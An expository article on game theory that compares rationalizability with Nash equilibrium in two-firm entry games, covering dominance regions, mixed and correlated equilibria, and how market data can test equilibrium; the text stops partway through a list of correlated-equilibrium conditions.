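# Rationalizability in two-player binary-choice games and the testing of equilibrium

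## The two-player binary game and what is being tested

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its smallest useful case has two players with two actions each, such as two airlines deciding whether to fly the same route or two shop chains deciding whether to open in the same town. To explain or predict such choices, an economist needs a solution concept, which is a rule that links the players' payoffs to their behaviour. The best known is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best response to what the other player does. Rationalizability is weaker. It requires only that each player have a sound reason for the choice, even if that reason rests on a wrong guess about the other player.

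Economists who study market entry usually assume that firms play an equilibrium, and use this assumption to infer firms' profits from their decisions. If the assumption is false, the profit estimates can be wrong, and so can any forecast based on them, such as how many towns would gain a second airline under a subsidy. Game theorists and econometricians, who fit economic models to data, therefore want to know whether records of firms' decisions can show that the assumption is false, or that it is true.

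### The payoff table

Two firms simultaneously choose whether to enter a market (action 1) or stay out (action 0). A firm that stays out earns zero. Firm i earns t_i if it enters alone and t_i + α_i if both firms enter, so t_i is its monopoly profit and α_i is the change in its profit when the rival also enters, normally negative. Firm 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm 2 stays out (0) | Firm 2 enters (1) |
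|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 stays out (0)** | 0, 0 | 0, t2 |
| **Firm 1 enters (1)** | t1, 0 | t1 + α1, t2 + α2 |

The notation comes from *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, 2008), which takes both α's to be negative, as one would for competitors. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (Li, 2026) sets up the same game but splits t_i into a part that depends on characteristics of the firm and its market that the researcher can measure, and a shock that the researcher cannot see.

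The zero for staying out looks like a special assumption, but it costs nothing as far as behaviour goes. Take any game with two players and two actions, and let player 1's four payoffs be whatever they are. Player 1 has to compare action 1 with action 0, once for the case where player 2 plays 0 and once for the case where player 2 plays 1. Write t1 for the gain from action 1 over action 0 in the first case and t1 + α1 for the gain in the second. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will play 1 with probability p, the expected gain from action 1 is

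(1 − p) · t1 + p · (t1 + α1) = t1 + p · α1.

Player 1 does best with action 1 when this number is positive and with action 0 when it is negative. The number depends on the original payoffs only through the two gains, so a player with the same gains and a zero payoff from action 0 would make the same choice under every belief. A more general lemma in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that adding a constant to a column of the row player's payoffs, or to a row of the column player's, leaves the set of equilibria unchanged.

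*Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) gives an example of a coordination game. Both players get 2 if both choose action 1, both get 1 if both choose action 0, and both get nothing if their actions differ. A player's gain from choosing action 1 instead of action 0 is 0 − 1 = −1 if the opponent plays 0, and 2 − 0 = 2 if the opponent plays 1. These payoffs therefore convert to t_i = −1 and α_i = 3 for each player. A positive α means that a player finds action 1 more attractive when the other player takes it too. If the two α's have opposite signs, one player finds action 1 more attractive when the other takes it, and the other player finds it less attractive, as when an inspector and a smuggler choose between two roads.

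When a player is certain of the opponent's choice, only the signs of the gains matter. Each player has two gains, each of which can be positive, negative or zero, so there are nine cases per player and 81 for the pair. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) reduces the 81 to 15 by ignoring differences in labelling.

The reduction does discard information about how good the outcomes are for the players. In a prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose between silence (0) and confession (1). Suppose each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 5 and the partner gets 0. Then t_i = 5 − 3 = 2 and t_i + α_i = 1 − 0 = 1. The reduced table gives each player 1 for mutual confession and 0 for mutual silence, which reverses their original ranking. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*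 (2017) contains a similar warning that when a game has two equilibria and one is better for both players, the reduction can remove that advantage. The reduced table can therefore be used to predict what people will do, but not to judge whether they are better off. This is only a slight problem in the entry game, because a firm that stays out does earn nothing from the market.

### From dominance to equilibrium

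The remaining examples use the same market size, with profits in millions of dollars a year. A rival's entry lowers either firm's profit by 4, so α1 = α2 = −4. Only the monopoly profits t1 and t2 vary.

A *strictly dominated* action gives a player a lower payoff than the other action whatever the opponent does. If t1 = 5, firm 1 earns 5 if it enters alone and 1 if it enters against a rival, so staying out is strictly dominated.

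A *best reply* to a belief is the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. If t2 = 3, firm 2 earns 3 by entering alone and loses 1 if its rival also enters. When firm 2 believes its rival will enter with probability p, its expected gain from entry is 3 − 4p, so entering is its best reply if p is below 3/4.

Here an action is strictly dominated exactly when no belief makes it a best reply, because t_i + p · α_i is linear in p. If the expression is below zero at both p = 0 and p = 1, it is below zero for every p in between.

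*Rationalizability* extends this from a player's own rationality to the player's beliefs about the other's rationality. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the idea independently. Bernheim assumes that each player assigns probabilities to the opponent's choices and maximises expected payoff, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. An action is rationalizable if a player can justify it as a best reply, using a chain of conjectures in which every action that anyone expects of anyone is also a best reply. Bernheim points out that, with two players, the rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions. With t1 = 5 and t2 = 3, firm 1 must enter, and firm 2 can foresee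 this and stays out, so (1,0) is the only rationalizable outcome.

*Level-k rationality* means surviving k rounds of that deletion. In the example just given, entering survives the first round for firm 2, because it is the best reply if its rival stays out, but not the second, so it is level-1 rational but not level-2 rational. When the players know each other's payoffs, two rounds are always enough in this game, leaving ties aside. If the first round removes nothing, later rounds won't either. If it leaves one player with a single action, the second round leaves the other player with only the best reply to that action.

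Level-k rationality, as Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer define it, differs from "level-k thinking" in behavioural economics, despite the similar name. Models of level-k thinking sort people into a few types, each with a fixed decision rule. One type, for example, deletes dominated actions twice and then best responds as if the opponent were equally likely to choose each remaining action. Level-k rationality bounds behaviour without assuming which belief within the bound a player holds.

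Now let t1 = t2 = 3. Each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out, so neither has a dominated action and nothing is deleted. All four outcomes are rationalizable, including the one where both firms enter and lose a million each. Firm 1 can justify entering by expecting firm 2 to stay out. It can justify that expectation by believing that firm 2 expects firm 1 to enter, because firm 2 thinks firm 1 expects it to stay out, and so on. Firm 2 can justify entering in the same way. Both firms' reasoning is consistent, but when both enter, each has wrongly expected the other to stay out.

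A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions, each the best reply to the other. At t1 = t2 = 3 there are two, (1,0) and (0,1).

A *mixed Nash equilibrium* is a pair of probability distributions over actions, each a best reply to the other. A player is willing to mix only when both actions have the same expected payoff. At t2 = 3 this requires 3 − 4p = 0, so each firm enters with probability 3/4 in the mixed equilibrium.

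### Reasonable beliefs and correct ones

Nash equilibrium adds to rationalizability the requirement that players' beliefs be correct. Bernheim stresses that this restriction on what players expect of one another does not follow from rationality alone. Brandl and Brandt explain the difference slightly differently. Rationalizability lets a player justify different actions by different beliefs. In the last example, a belief below 3/4 justifies entering and a belief above 3/4 justifies staying out, and rationalizability allows both. Suppose instead that a player's plausible actions must all be best replies to the same belief, and must stay plausible when the implausible ones are removed. Then in almost all two-player games, the plausible actions are those of some Nash equilibrium. In the entry game, the only belief that supports both actions is exactly 3/4, the mixed-equilibrium probability.

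Correct beliefs are plausible in some circumstances. Bernheim's example is a conversation before play. If the players reach a non-binding agreement, they can expect each other to keep it only if it is an equilibrium, since otherwise one of them gains by breaking it. Custom can also make correct beliefs plausible. But both are weak grounds for assuming correct beliefs when there are several equilibria, as in the entry game with t1 = t2 = 3, where each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it has the market to itself.

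Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, proved that the probabilities two players assign to each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows the probabilities the other assigns. Here "know" means only "assign probability one to". The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

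The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. Two airlines that have competed on hundreds of routes may each have a fair idea of what the other expects, while two chains considering whether to open in an unfamiliar town may have no idea. In the chains' case, equilibrium is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

### What the researcher sees

The evidence is usually a list of markets with a record of which firms entered each. From a long list the researcher can work out how often each of the four outcomes occurs. The firms know t1 and t2 in their own market when they decide. The researcher does not, and knows at most how t1 and t2 are distributed across markets, perhaps with the help of observed features such as the distance from a market to each airline's existing network. Laboratory experiments are the exception, because there the experimenter sets the payoffs. (When each firm knows only its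 own payoff the analysis changes, and a later section takes up that case.)

In a two-firm entry game, both (1,0) and (0,1) are equilibria at some payoffs, and the model does not determine which one the firms play. Different selection rules, combined with different values of the competition effect, can therefore generate the same outcome frequencies. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) describes this problem for pure equilibria. If firm 1 is alone in 40 per cent of markets and firm 2 in 20 per cent, firm 1 may have higher profits, or it may just be the more frequent entrant in markets where either firm could have entered alone. Elie Tamer's work in 2003 made this the standard example for econometricians who want to learn about payoffs without assuming a selection rule, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) surveys the work that followed.

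On Aumann and Brandenburger's reading of mixed equilibrium, each firm takes a definite action rather than randomizing, and the 3/4 describes what each firm believes about the other. For 3/4 to appear in the data as a frequency, firms must on average enter as often as their rivals expect, which is a further assumption that does not follow from the theorem.

### The question

Every Nash equilibrium is rationalizable. Each action a player might take in equilibrium is a best reply to the other player's behaviour, which itself consists of best replies, and repeating this reasoning gives the endless chain of conjectures that rationalizability requires. Rationalizable play could therefore produce any data that equilibrium play could. Evidence against equilibrium in particular, rather than against rational play in general, can come only from payoffs at which equilibrium allows less than rationalizability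 does.

In the example with t1 = 5 and t2 = 3, both solution concepts give (1,0). A market where firm 2 entered alone would contradict both, and one where firm 1 entered alone would not favor either. In the example with t1 = t2 = 3, rationalizability allows all four outcomes in any proportions, while equilibrium allows only some proportions. A test of equilibrium therefore starts by separating the payoffs for which the two concepts make the same predictions from those for which they don't.

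If a researcher does this and the record passes, the test has established only that the firms could have been playing equilibria, not that they were. *Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* (Liao 2020) makes this distinction precise, building on definitions by Trevor Breusch. An assumption is *refutable* if there is some possible distribution of outcomes that no model satisfying the assumption could generate. It is *confirmable* if there is some distribution that no model violating the assumption could generate. An assumption can be refutable without being confirmable.

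Whether pure equilibrium can be refuted depends on what the researcher can observe. In Liao's example, each member of a couple wants to match the other's choice for the evening. Pure equilibrium implies that they choose alike, so a researcher who sees both choices can refute it with a single mismatch. A researcher who sees only one partner's choices can never refute it.

The entry game shows why passing the test is weak evidence of equilibrium. Let t1 = t2 = 3 in every town, and suppose that both firms enter in 9/16 of the towns, neither enters in 1/16, and each enters alone in 3/16. Two firms entering independently with probability 3/4 would produce these frequencies, so the mixed equilibrium fits the data perfectly. Now suppose that in 9/16 of the towns each firm was sure the other would stay out, in 1/16 each was sure the other would enter, and in the rest both correctly expected which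 one would enter. The frequencies are the same, but the firms were mistaken about each other in ten towns out of sixteen. When the researcher must also estimate the payoffs, a wrong account of behaviour can match the data even more easily, because the estimates can shift to fit it. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, call a solution concept discernible when the data can settle whether it generated them.

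## Dividing the payoff space by eliminating dominated actions

Leaving ties aside, deleting dominated actions either settles the outcome of the game or removes nothing, depending on the payoffs. To find out which, a researcher checks whether either player has a *dominant* action, one that strictly dominates the player's other action and so is the best reply to every belief.

### One player at a time

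If both of player i's gains from action 1, t_i and t_i + α_i, are positive, action 1 is dominant. If both are negative, action 0 is dominant. If they have opposite signs, the better action depends on what the opponent does, so the player has no dominant action and is *undecided*.

The possible values of t_i have two thresholds, 0, where t_i changes sign, and −α_i, where t_i + α_i changes sign. Whatever the sign of α_i, action 1 is dominant above both thresholds, action 0 is dominant below both, and the player is undecided between them. In the entry example, α_i = −4, so the thresholds are 0 and 4, and a firm with a monopoly profit of 3 is undecided. In the coordination game, α_i = 3, so the thresholds are −3 and 0, and a player with t_i = −1 is undecided.

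A player with no dominated action does best by choosing the opposite of the opponent's action if α_i is negative and the same action if α_i is positive.

A player is indifferent between the two actions when they believe the opponent plays 1 with probability −t_i/α_i, so the player is undecided exactly when this number lies between 0 and 1. In the entry example, it is 3/4 for a firm with t_i = 3, which is undecided, and 5/4 for a firm with t_i = 5, which is not. Molinari and Rosen (2007), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Games*, describe the payoffs at which deletion removes nothing as those where the number lies between 0 and 1 for both players.

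### Nine cells for two competitors

Each player's t_i falls into one of three ranges, so the plane of all pairs (t1, t2) divides into nine cells. For two competitors with α1 = α2 = −4, deletion leaves these outcomes:

| | t2 below 0 | t2 between 0 and 4 | t2 above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **t1 above 4** | (1,0), round 1 | (1,0), round 2 | (1,1), round 1 |
| **t1 between 0 and 4** | (1,0), round 2 | all four outcomes | (0,1), round 2 |
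| **t1 below 0** | (0,0), round 1 | (0,1), round 2 | (0,1), round 1 |

In the four corner cells both firms have a dominant action, so the first round of deletion determines the outcome. At t1 = 6 and t2 = 5, for instance, each firm profits even if the other enters, so both enter.

In the four edge cells, one firm has a dominant action and the other does not. The first round removes the dominated action. In the second round, the other firm chooses its best reply to its rival's remaining action. If t1 = 3 and t2 = −1, firm 2 would lose money even as a monopolist, so it stays out. Firm 1 can then count on having the market to itself, so it enters.

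In the middle cell both firms are undecided, as at t1 = t2 = 3, and deletion removes nothing.

Deletion takes at most two rounds because the players have four actions between them and each must keep at least one. If each player had three actions, it could take up to four rounds.

Two of the papers that use this division count its regions differently. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer count nine after one round of elimination: four with one possible outcome, four with two, and a middle square where all four outcomes are possible. Their count is for firms that do not know each other's payoffs. Such a firm often cannot tell whether its rival has a dominant action, so it cannot simply reply to that action as a fully informed firm would. Kashaev and Salcedo, whose firms know both payoffs, count after two rounds and group together the cells that lead to the same outcome. This gives four *dominance regions*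 with one outcome each and a *multiplicity region*, which is the middle cell. For two competitors, (1,0) takes up three of the nine cells, (0,1) another three, and (1,1) and (0,0) one corner each.

### Positive and opposite effects

The same procedure works when both α's are positive, as with two shops that draw customers to each other. The thresholds are now 0 and a negative number, and an undecided player copies the opponent. An undecided shop 2 opens if shop 1 will open regardless, and stays away if shop 1 will stay away regardless. The edge cells therefore go to (1,1) and (0,0), which have three cells each, while (1,0) and (0,1) have one corner each.

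This case is the same as the one for competitors, with one player's actions renamed. Molinari and Rosen reverse the order of firm 2's two actions, so that staying out counts as the higher one. This changes the sign of both α's, and the game between competitors becomes one in which each player's higher action makes the other's higher action more attractive. A theorem by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts about such games implies that if there is only one equilibrium, eliminating dominated actions leads to it. The renaming works for two competing firms but not for three or more.

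If the α's have opposite signs, renaming actions can't make them match, because it changes both signs. The smuggler and the inspector, for example, each choose between road 0 and road 1. The smuggler (player 1) wants to avoid the inspector, so α1 is negative, and the inspector (player 2) wants to meet the smuggler, so α2 is positive. If a flood forces the smuggler onto road 0, the inspector goes there too and the outcome is (0,0). If the inspector has a reason to be on road 0 whatever the smuggler does, an undecided smuggler takes road 1 and the outcome is (1,0). Each of the four outcomes takes up one corner cell and one edge cell.

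In all three cases, both players are undecided in the middle cell, so deletion removes nothing and all four outcomes are rationalizable. With opposite signs, the conjectures that justify an action form a circle. The smuggler takes road 1 because he expects the inspector on road 0. He expects her there because he thinks she expects him on road 0. He would take road 0 if he expected her on road 1, and she would go to road 1 if she expected him there. The circle includes both actions of both players, so it justifies all of them.

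A researcher who assumes only rationalizability therefore cannot use outcomes from the multiplicity region to tell whether the players are competitors, partners, or a pursuer and a fugitive. The region matters for testing equilibrium because the three games have very different equilibria there.

### How often deletion settles the outcome

Suppose that t1 and t2 vary across markets as independent standard normal variables and that α1 = α2 = −1, so the thresholds are 0 and 1. Staying out is dominant for a firm with probability 0.500, entering is dominant with probability 0.159, and the firm is undecided with probability 0.341. Since t1 and t2 are independent, the probability of each cell is the product of the two firms' probabilities.

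Deletion leaves only (1,1) with probability 0.159 × 0.159 = 0.025 and only (0,0) with probability 0.500 × 0.500 = 0.250. It leaves only (1,0) in three cases: firm 1 always enters and firm 2 always stays out (0.079), firm 1 always enters and firm 2 is undecided (0.054), or firm 1 is undecided and firm 2 always stays out (0.171). These sum to 0.304, and by symmetry (0,1) has the same probability. The multiplicity region, where both firms are undecided, has the remaining probability of 0.117, which is 0.341 squared.

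Changing the signs of the α's while keeping their size moves probability between the outcomes but leaves the multiplicity region at 0.117:

| Outcome left by deletion | α1 = α2 = −1 | α1 = α2 = +1 | α1 = −1, α2 = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.025 | 0.591 | 0.133 |
| (1,0) | 0.304 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| (0,1) | 0.304 | 0.079 | 0.421 |
| (0,0) | 0.250 | 0.133 | 0.250 |
| All four (multiplicity region) | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

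The multiplicity region is a rectangle with sides |α1| and |α2|, so it grows as the players affect each other more. In the normal example with two competitors, its probability is 0.037 when α1 and α2 are both −0.5 and 0.228 when both are −2. It can't exceed 0.250, because a market is in the region only if both monopoly profits are positive.

If either α is zero, the rectangular region has no area. A player with α_i = 0 gains the same amount from action 1 whatever the opponent does, and so always has a dominant action. The opponent may not have one, but the second round of elimination then determines the opponent's choice. Econometricians who wanted a model that gives exactly one outcome at every payoff used to impose this condition, α1 · α2 = 0. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* points out that the condition rules out the two-way influence that researchers usually set out to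 measure.

The multiplicity region's probability also depends on how attractive the markets are. Suppose that observed market features, such as population, add the same amount to both firms' t_i. The probability is highest, at 0.147, when they add 0.5, which puts the average monopoly profit halfway between the thresholds. If they add 2, most markets can support both firms, and the probability falls to 0.018. Markets where a single firm would make a modest profit are therefore the most useful for distinguishing equilibrium from rationalizability.

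Independence between t1 and t2 is a strong assumption, because a market with many customers is good for both firms. If instead t1 = t2 in every market and both α's are −1, the multiplicity region has probability 0.341, almost three times as much as under independence. Deletion then leaves only (0,0) with probability 0.500 and only (1,1) with probability 0.159, and it never leaves entry by a single firm as the only outcome. Real markets may be close to this case. Chesher and Rosen (2020), in *Econometric Modeling of Interdependent Discrete Choice with Applications to Market Structure*, studied which of 7,882 American air routes had low-cost carriers, other airlines, both or neither in the second quarter of 2010. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between the unobserved parts of the two groups' profits is 0.84 to 0.99.

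With independent payoffs and α1 = α2 = −1, the corner cells have a total probability of 0.434 and the edge cells 0.450. About half of what deletion settles therefore depends on the second round, in which one player must expect the other to choose the dominant action. People do not always do this. In 2015, Terri Kneeland ran an experiment with games in which one player has a dominant action, the next must reply to it, the next must reply to that, and so on. Healy (2024) reports in *Epistemic Experiments* that 93 per cent of her subjects were rational, while 71 per cent were rational and also believed that others were.

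Healy's experiments show a difficulty besides trust. He asked subjects what they expected their opponents to do and then observed their choices. In a two-by-two game that can be solved by two rounds of deletion, many subjects were nearly certain that the opponent would take the dominant action but still did not choose the best reply. He suspects that they were avoiding the chance of a low payment. Outcomes that contradict the division should therefore be more common in edge cells than in corner cells, even among people who rarely choose a dominated action.

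### Mistakes in drawing the regions

A wrong sign for α moves the undecided range to the other side of zero, and the airline data show how easily this can happen. When Chesher and Rosen used only the number of carrier groups on each route, they estimated that the presence of other airlines raises low-cost carriers' profits by 1.26 standard deviations of the unobserved part of profit. A test firmly rejected an effect of zero. When they also accounted for which group was present, the 95 per cent interval for the same effect ran from −1.65 to −1.20. They think this conflict suggests the model may be misspecified. When they dropped the assumption that the unobserved parts follow a normal distribution, the intervals became much wider but still determined the signs of the effects.

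The mistaken estimate can seriously distort a test. Using all the data, the best-fitting effects are −1.44 for low-cost carriers and −1.37 for other airlines. Consider a route where each group would earn 0.5 alone. Under these estimates, neither group has a dominated action, and it is an equilibrium for only the other airlines to serve the route. With the mistaken effect of +1.26, low-cost carriers would earn 0.5 alone and 1.76 alongside the others, so they would seem certain to enter and the other airlines certain to stay out. A researcher who observed only the other airlines on the route would then count this as evidence against rationality itself.

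Another mistake is to put money in the table when the players care about something else. The usual worry is risk aversion, which does matter in larger games. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, showed that the set of rationalizable actions grows as players become more risk-averse, as long as their ranking of the definite outcomes stays the same. Suppose a player has one action that always pays 1 and two risky actions that pay 3 or 0 depending on what the opponent does, with one paying 3 whenever the other pays 0. Tossing a coin between the two risky actions gives 1.5 on average whatever the opponent does, so the safe action is dominated. For a player who values 3 only 1.8 times as much as 1, the coin toss is worth 0.9, which is less than 1, so the safe action is not dominated.

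With two actions this cannot happen, because only the other action can dominate an action, and risk aversion doesn't change which of the two pays more against each choice by the opponent. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, study in general how changing payoffs changes the undominated actions. They find that curvature, which is how risk aversion enters a payoff function, is essential when mixtures can dominate but not when only single actions can. A risk-averse player in a two-by-two game with fixed money payoffs therefore stays in the same cell. Risk aversion does change the belief at which the player is indifferent, which affects predictions inside the multiplicity region, including the mixed equilibrium. For example, if a firm with t_i = 3 and α_i = −4 counts each dollar lost as two, it is indifferent when 3(1 − p) − 2p = 0, so it enters only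 if it thinks its rival's probability of entry is below 3/5, compared with 3/4 for a risk-neutral firm.

Risk aversion can still move a firm to another cell if the table lists average profits and the actual profits are uncertain. The firm with t1 = 5 earns on average 5 alone and 1 against a rival. If its profit is equally likely to be 8 above or 8 below the average, it earns 9 or loses 7 against a rival. If it also counts losses double, entering against a rival is worth (9 − 14)/2 = −2.5 to it, while entering alone is worth (13 − 6)/2 = 3.5. The firm is therefore undecided, although entry is dominant at average profits. If its rival has t2 = 3 and faces no uncertainty, the market belongs in the multiplicity region, but a researcher who used average profits would have predicted (1,0).

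Even when the payments are known, concern for the other player can move a game to a different region of the payoff space. In the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, mutual silence pays 3 each, mutual confession pays 1 each, and a lone confessor gets 5 while the partner gets 0. Suppose each player adds w times the other's payment to their own. The gain from confessing is then 2 − 3w if the other stays silent and 1 − 4w if the other confesses. Confession is dominant when w is below 1/4, and silence is dominant when w is above 2/3. When w is between these values for both players, neither action is dominant and the game is in the multiplicity region.

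Healy measured how common such preferences are by asking subjects to compare each possible pair of payments with lotteries, which reveals how much they value the pair. In his prisoner's dilemma, about a third of subjects had non-selfish preferences, and a fifth thought their opponent was most likely not selfish. He borrows the economist Jörgen Weibull's distinction between a game, whose table lists what outcomes are worth to the players, and a game form, whose table lists dollars. Measuring preferences removes only part of the problem. About half of the cooperators acted in line with their stated preferences and beliefs, but many others cooperated even though defecting was dominant by their own valuations.

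Ties occur when t_i or t_i + α_i is exactly zero. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer assume that t_i varies continuously, and Kashaev and Salcedo assume normal shocks, so ties have probability zero in both papers. Experimenters tend to choose round numbers, so they can create ties by accident. If t1 = t2 = 4 and α1 = α2 = −4, each firm earns 4 if it enters alone and 0 if both enter. Entering is better than staying out if the rival stays out, but the two actions pay the same if the rival enters, so strict dominance eliminates neither action.

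If a researcher deletes staying out anyway, the result depends on the order of deletion. If it is deleted for firm 1 first, firm 2 is certain to face a rival and earns zero whether or not it enters, so (1,0) and (1,1) both survive. Starting with firm 2 leaves (0,1) and (1,1), and deleting it for both firms at once leaves only (1,1). An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing payoffs that keep each player's gain from entering away from zero, both when the rival enters and when it stays out.

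## What each theory of play allows where elimination stops

In the multiplicity region, where neither player has a dominant action, rationalizability allows all four outcomes in any proportions, whatever the signs of α1 and α2. Nash equilibrium allows less, and how much less depends on those signs.

### Equilibria by sign

When both α's are negative, each player wants to do the opposite of the other, so the pure equilibria are (1,0) and (0,1). When both are positive, each player wants to copy the other, so the pure equilibria are (0,0) and (1,1). When the signs differ, there is no pure equilibrium. The inspector wants to be on the same road as the smuggler, who wants to be on a different one, so at every outcome one of them would gain by switching.

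All three cases also have exactly one mixed equilibrium. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose action 1. Player 2's expected gain from action 1 is t2 + p1 · α2, and player 2 is willing to mix only if this is zero. Player 1 is willing to mix only if t1 + p2 · α1 is zero. Therefore

p1 = −t2/α2 and p2 = −t1/α1.

Both numbers lie strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when the payoffs are in the multiplicity region. Leaving ties aside, one player can't mix alone, because a player who faces a definite action has only one best reply.

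Suppose a rival's entry lowers each firm's profit by 1, so α1 = α2 = −1, and that t1 = 0.4 and t2 = 0.7. Then p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.4. The firms randomize independently, so the mixed equilibrium gives (1,0) with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, (0,1) with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, (1,1) with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and (0,0) with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

Reversing the signs of a player's t_i and α_i together leaves the ratio −t_i/α_i unchanged, so the same mixed equilibrium can illustrate all three cases:

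| | Two competitors | Two partners | Fugitive (1) and pursuer (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1, α2 | −1, −1 | +1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| t1, t2 | 0.4, 0.7 | −0.4, −0.7 | 0.4, −0.7 |
| Pure equilibria | (1,0) and (0,1) | (0,0) and (1,1) | none |
| Mixed equilibrium | p1 = 0.7, p2 = 0.4 | p1 = 0.7, p2 = 0.4 | p1 = 0.7, p2 = 0.4 |

Each firm's probability of entry depends on the other firm's payoffs. Firm 2 has the higher monopoly profit in the first column, yet it enters less often than firm 1. If a subsidy raised t1 from 0.4 to 0.6, firm 1 would still enter with probability 0.7, but firm 2's probability of entry would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 because firm 2 would have to enter more often to keep firm 1 indifferent.

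That is an odd way for firms to respond to a subsidy, but the available evidence doesn't support considering only pure equilibria. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, studied contractors' decisions to bid on highway projects in California. They found that the contractors were more likely to play an equilibrium if it used mixed strategies, and also if it maximized their joint profits. Their model assumes that the contractors play some equilibrium, so it compares equilibria only with each other.

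### Too many predictions, or none

A model restricted to pure equilibria gives no single prediction in the multiplicity region, but the reason differs across the three cases. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, separates two kinds of failure, which Chesher and Rosen (2020), in *Structural modeling of simultaneous discrete choice*, call incompleteness and incoherence. A model is *incomplete* if it allows more than one outcome at some payoffs, and *incoherent* if it allows none at some payoffs. Earlier econometric papers often called both problems incoherence. With pure equilibria only, the model of competitors and the model of partners are incomplete, and the model of a fugitive and a pursuer is incoherent.

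An incomplete model still makes some predictions. Between competitors, exactly one firm enters in both pure equilibria, so the model predicts the number of entrants but not which firm enters. Between partners, the two players take the same action in both pure equilibria, so the model predicts that the difference between their actions is zero.

Where a model is incoherent, it predicts no outcome to compare with the data. Chesher and Rosen list the ways researchers have dealt with this. Some assume that payoffs in the incoherent region never occur, some add a rule that picks an outcome there, and some restrict the α's so that the region disappears. None of these helps test equilibrium, because each replaces the theory with an extra assumption at the payoffs where equilibrium and rationalizability differ. Allowing mixed equilibria removes the problem, since a game with finitely many actions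 always has at least one equilibrium when players can mix.

### The Nash triangle

Suppose a researcher has records from many markets, all with t = (0.4, 0.7) and α1 = α2 = −1. Even if the firms in every market play an equilibrium, they need not play the same one everywhere. Firm 1 may have the market to itself in some markets, firm 2 may in others, and both may mix in the rest. The outcome frequencies are then a weighted average of the three equilibria's distributions, with weights that the theory does not specify. Kashaev and Salcedo define the Nash hypothesis to permit any such average, because economists do not agree on which equilibria are more likely.

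Let w be the share of markets that play the mixed equilibrium. Only these markets have two entrants or none, so (1,1) has frequency 0.28w and (0,0) has frequency 0.18w, a ratio of 14 to 9 whatever w is. For example, if each of the three equilibria occurs in a third of the markets, the frequencies are 0.473 for (1,0), 0.373 for (0,1), 0.093 for (1,1) and 0.060 for (0,0).

The ratio comes directly from the payoffs. For any two competitors in the multiplicity region,

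frequency of (1,1) ÷ frequency of (0,0) = t1 · t2 ÷ [(t1 + α1) · (t2 + α2)].

The numerator is the product of what the firms earn alone, and the denominator is the product of what they lose when both enter. Here the ratio is (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28 / 0.18.

Equilibrium also limits the share of markets that both firms enter to 28 per cent and the share that neither enters to 18 per cent, because w can't exceed one. When the firms mix, one sometimes enters alone, so (1,0) must be at least one and a half times as frequent as (1,1).

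There is a convenient geometric picture of this. A distribution over four outcomes consists of four probabilities that add up to one, so three numbers fix it, and the set of all distributions is a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners and four triangular faces. Each corner stands for one outcome that occurs for certain. Rationalizability allows every point of the solid. The Nash mixtures form a flat triangle inside it, with corners at certain (1,0), certain (0,1) and the mixed equilibrium. A flat triangle has no volume, so if a researcher knew the payoffs and the exact frequencies, almost any non-equilibrium behaviour would show up as a departure from the triangle. (The next section deals with samples, in which frequencies are never exact.)

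Two partners also have a triangle of this kind, but the outcomes in a fixed ratio are the mismatches, (1,0) and (0,1). In the partners' example, that ratio is 0.42 to 0.12, or 7 to 2. For a fugitive and a pursuer, there is only one equilibrium to average, so the triangle shrinks to a point and equilibrium allows only the probabilities 0.42, 0.12, 0.28 and 0.18. Mixed equilibrium's prediction is therefore most exact for the sign pattern where pure equilibrium makes no prediction.

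### Correlated equilibrium

The Nash triangle is based on the assumption that firms choose independently when they don't know which equilibrium to expect. They may instead have hints about each other's plans. Robert Aumann introduced *correlated equilibrium* in 1974 to cover this possibility. Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, explain it with a mediator who draws one of the four outcomes at random, using probabilities that both players know. The mediator then privately advises each player to take their action in that outcome. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following the advice when the other does too.

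*Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) uses a traffic light as an example of a mediator. Each driver sees only one light. A driver who sees green can infer that the other driver probably has a red light, and so drives on.

Write q10 for the probability of (1,0), and similarly for the other outcomes. A firm that hears "enter" knows that the drawn outcome is one of the two in which it enters, and it weighs its profit in those two by their probabilities. For firm 1 to obey, t1 · q10 + (t1 + α1) · q11 must not be negative. The other three pieces of advice give similar conditions. For t = (0.4, 0.7) and α1 = α2 = −1, the four conditions are:

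- firm 1 enters when told to if 0.4 · q10 ≥ 0.6 · q11;
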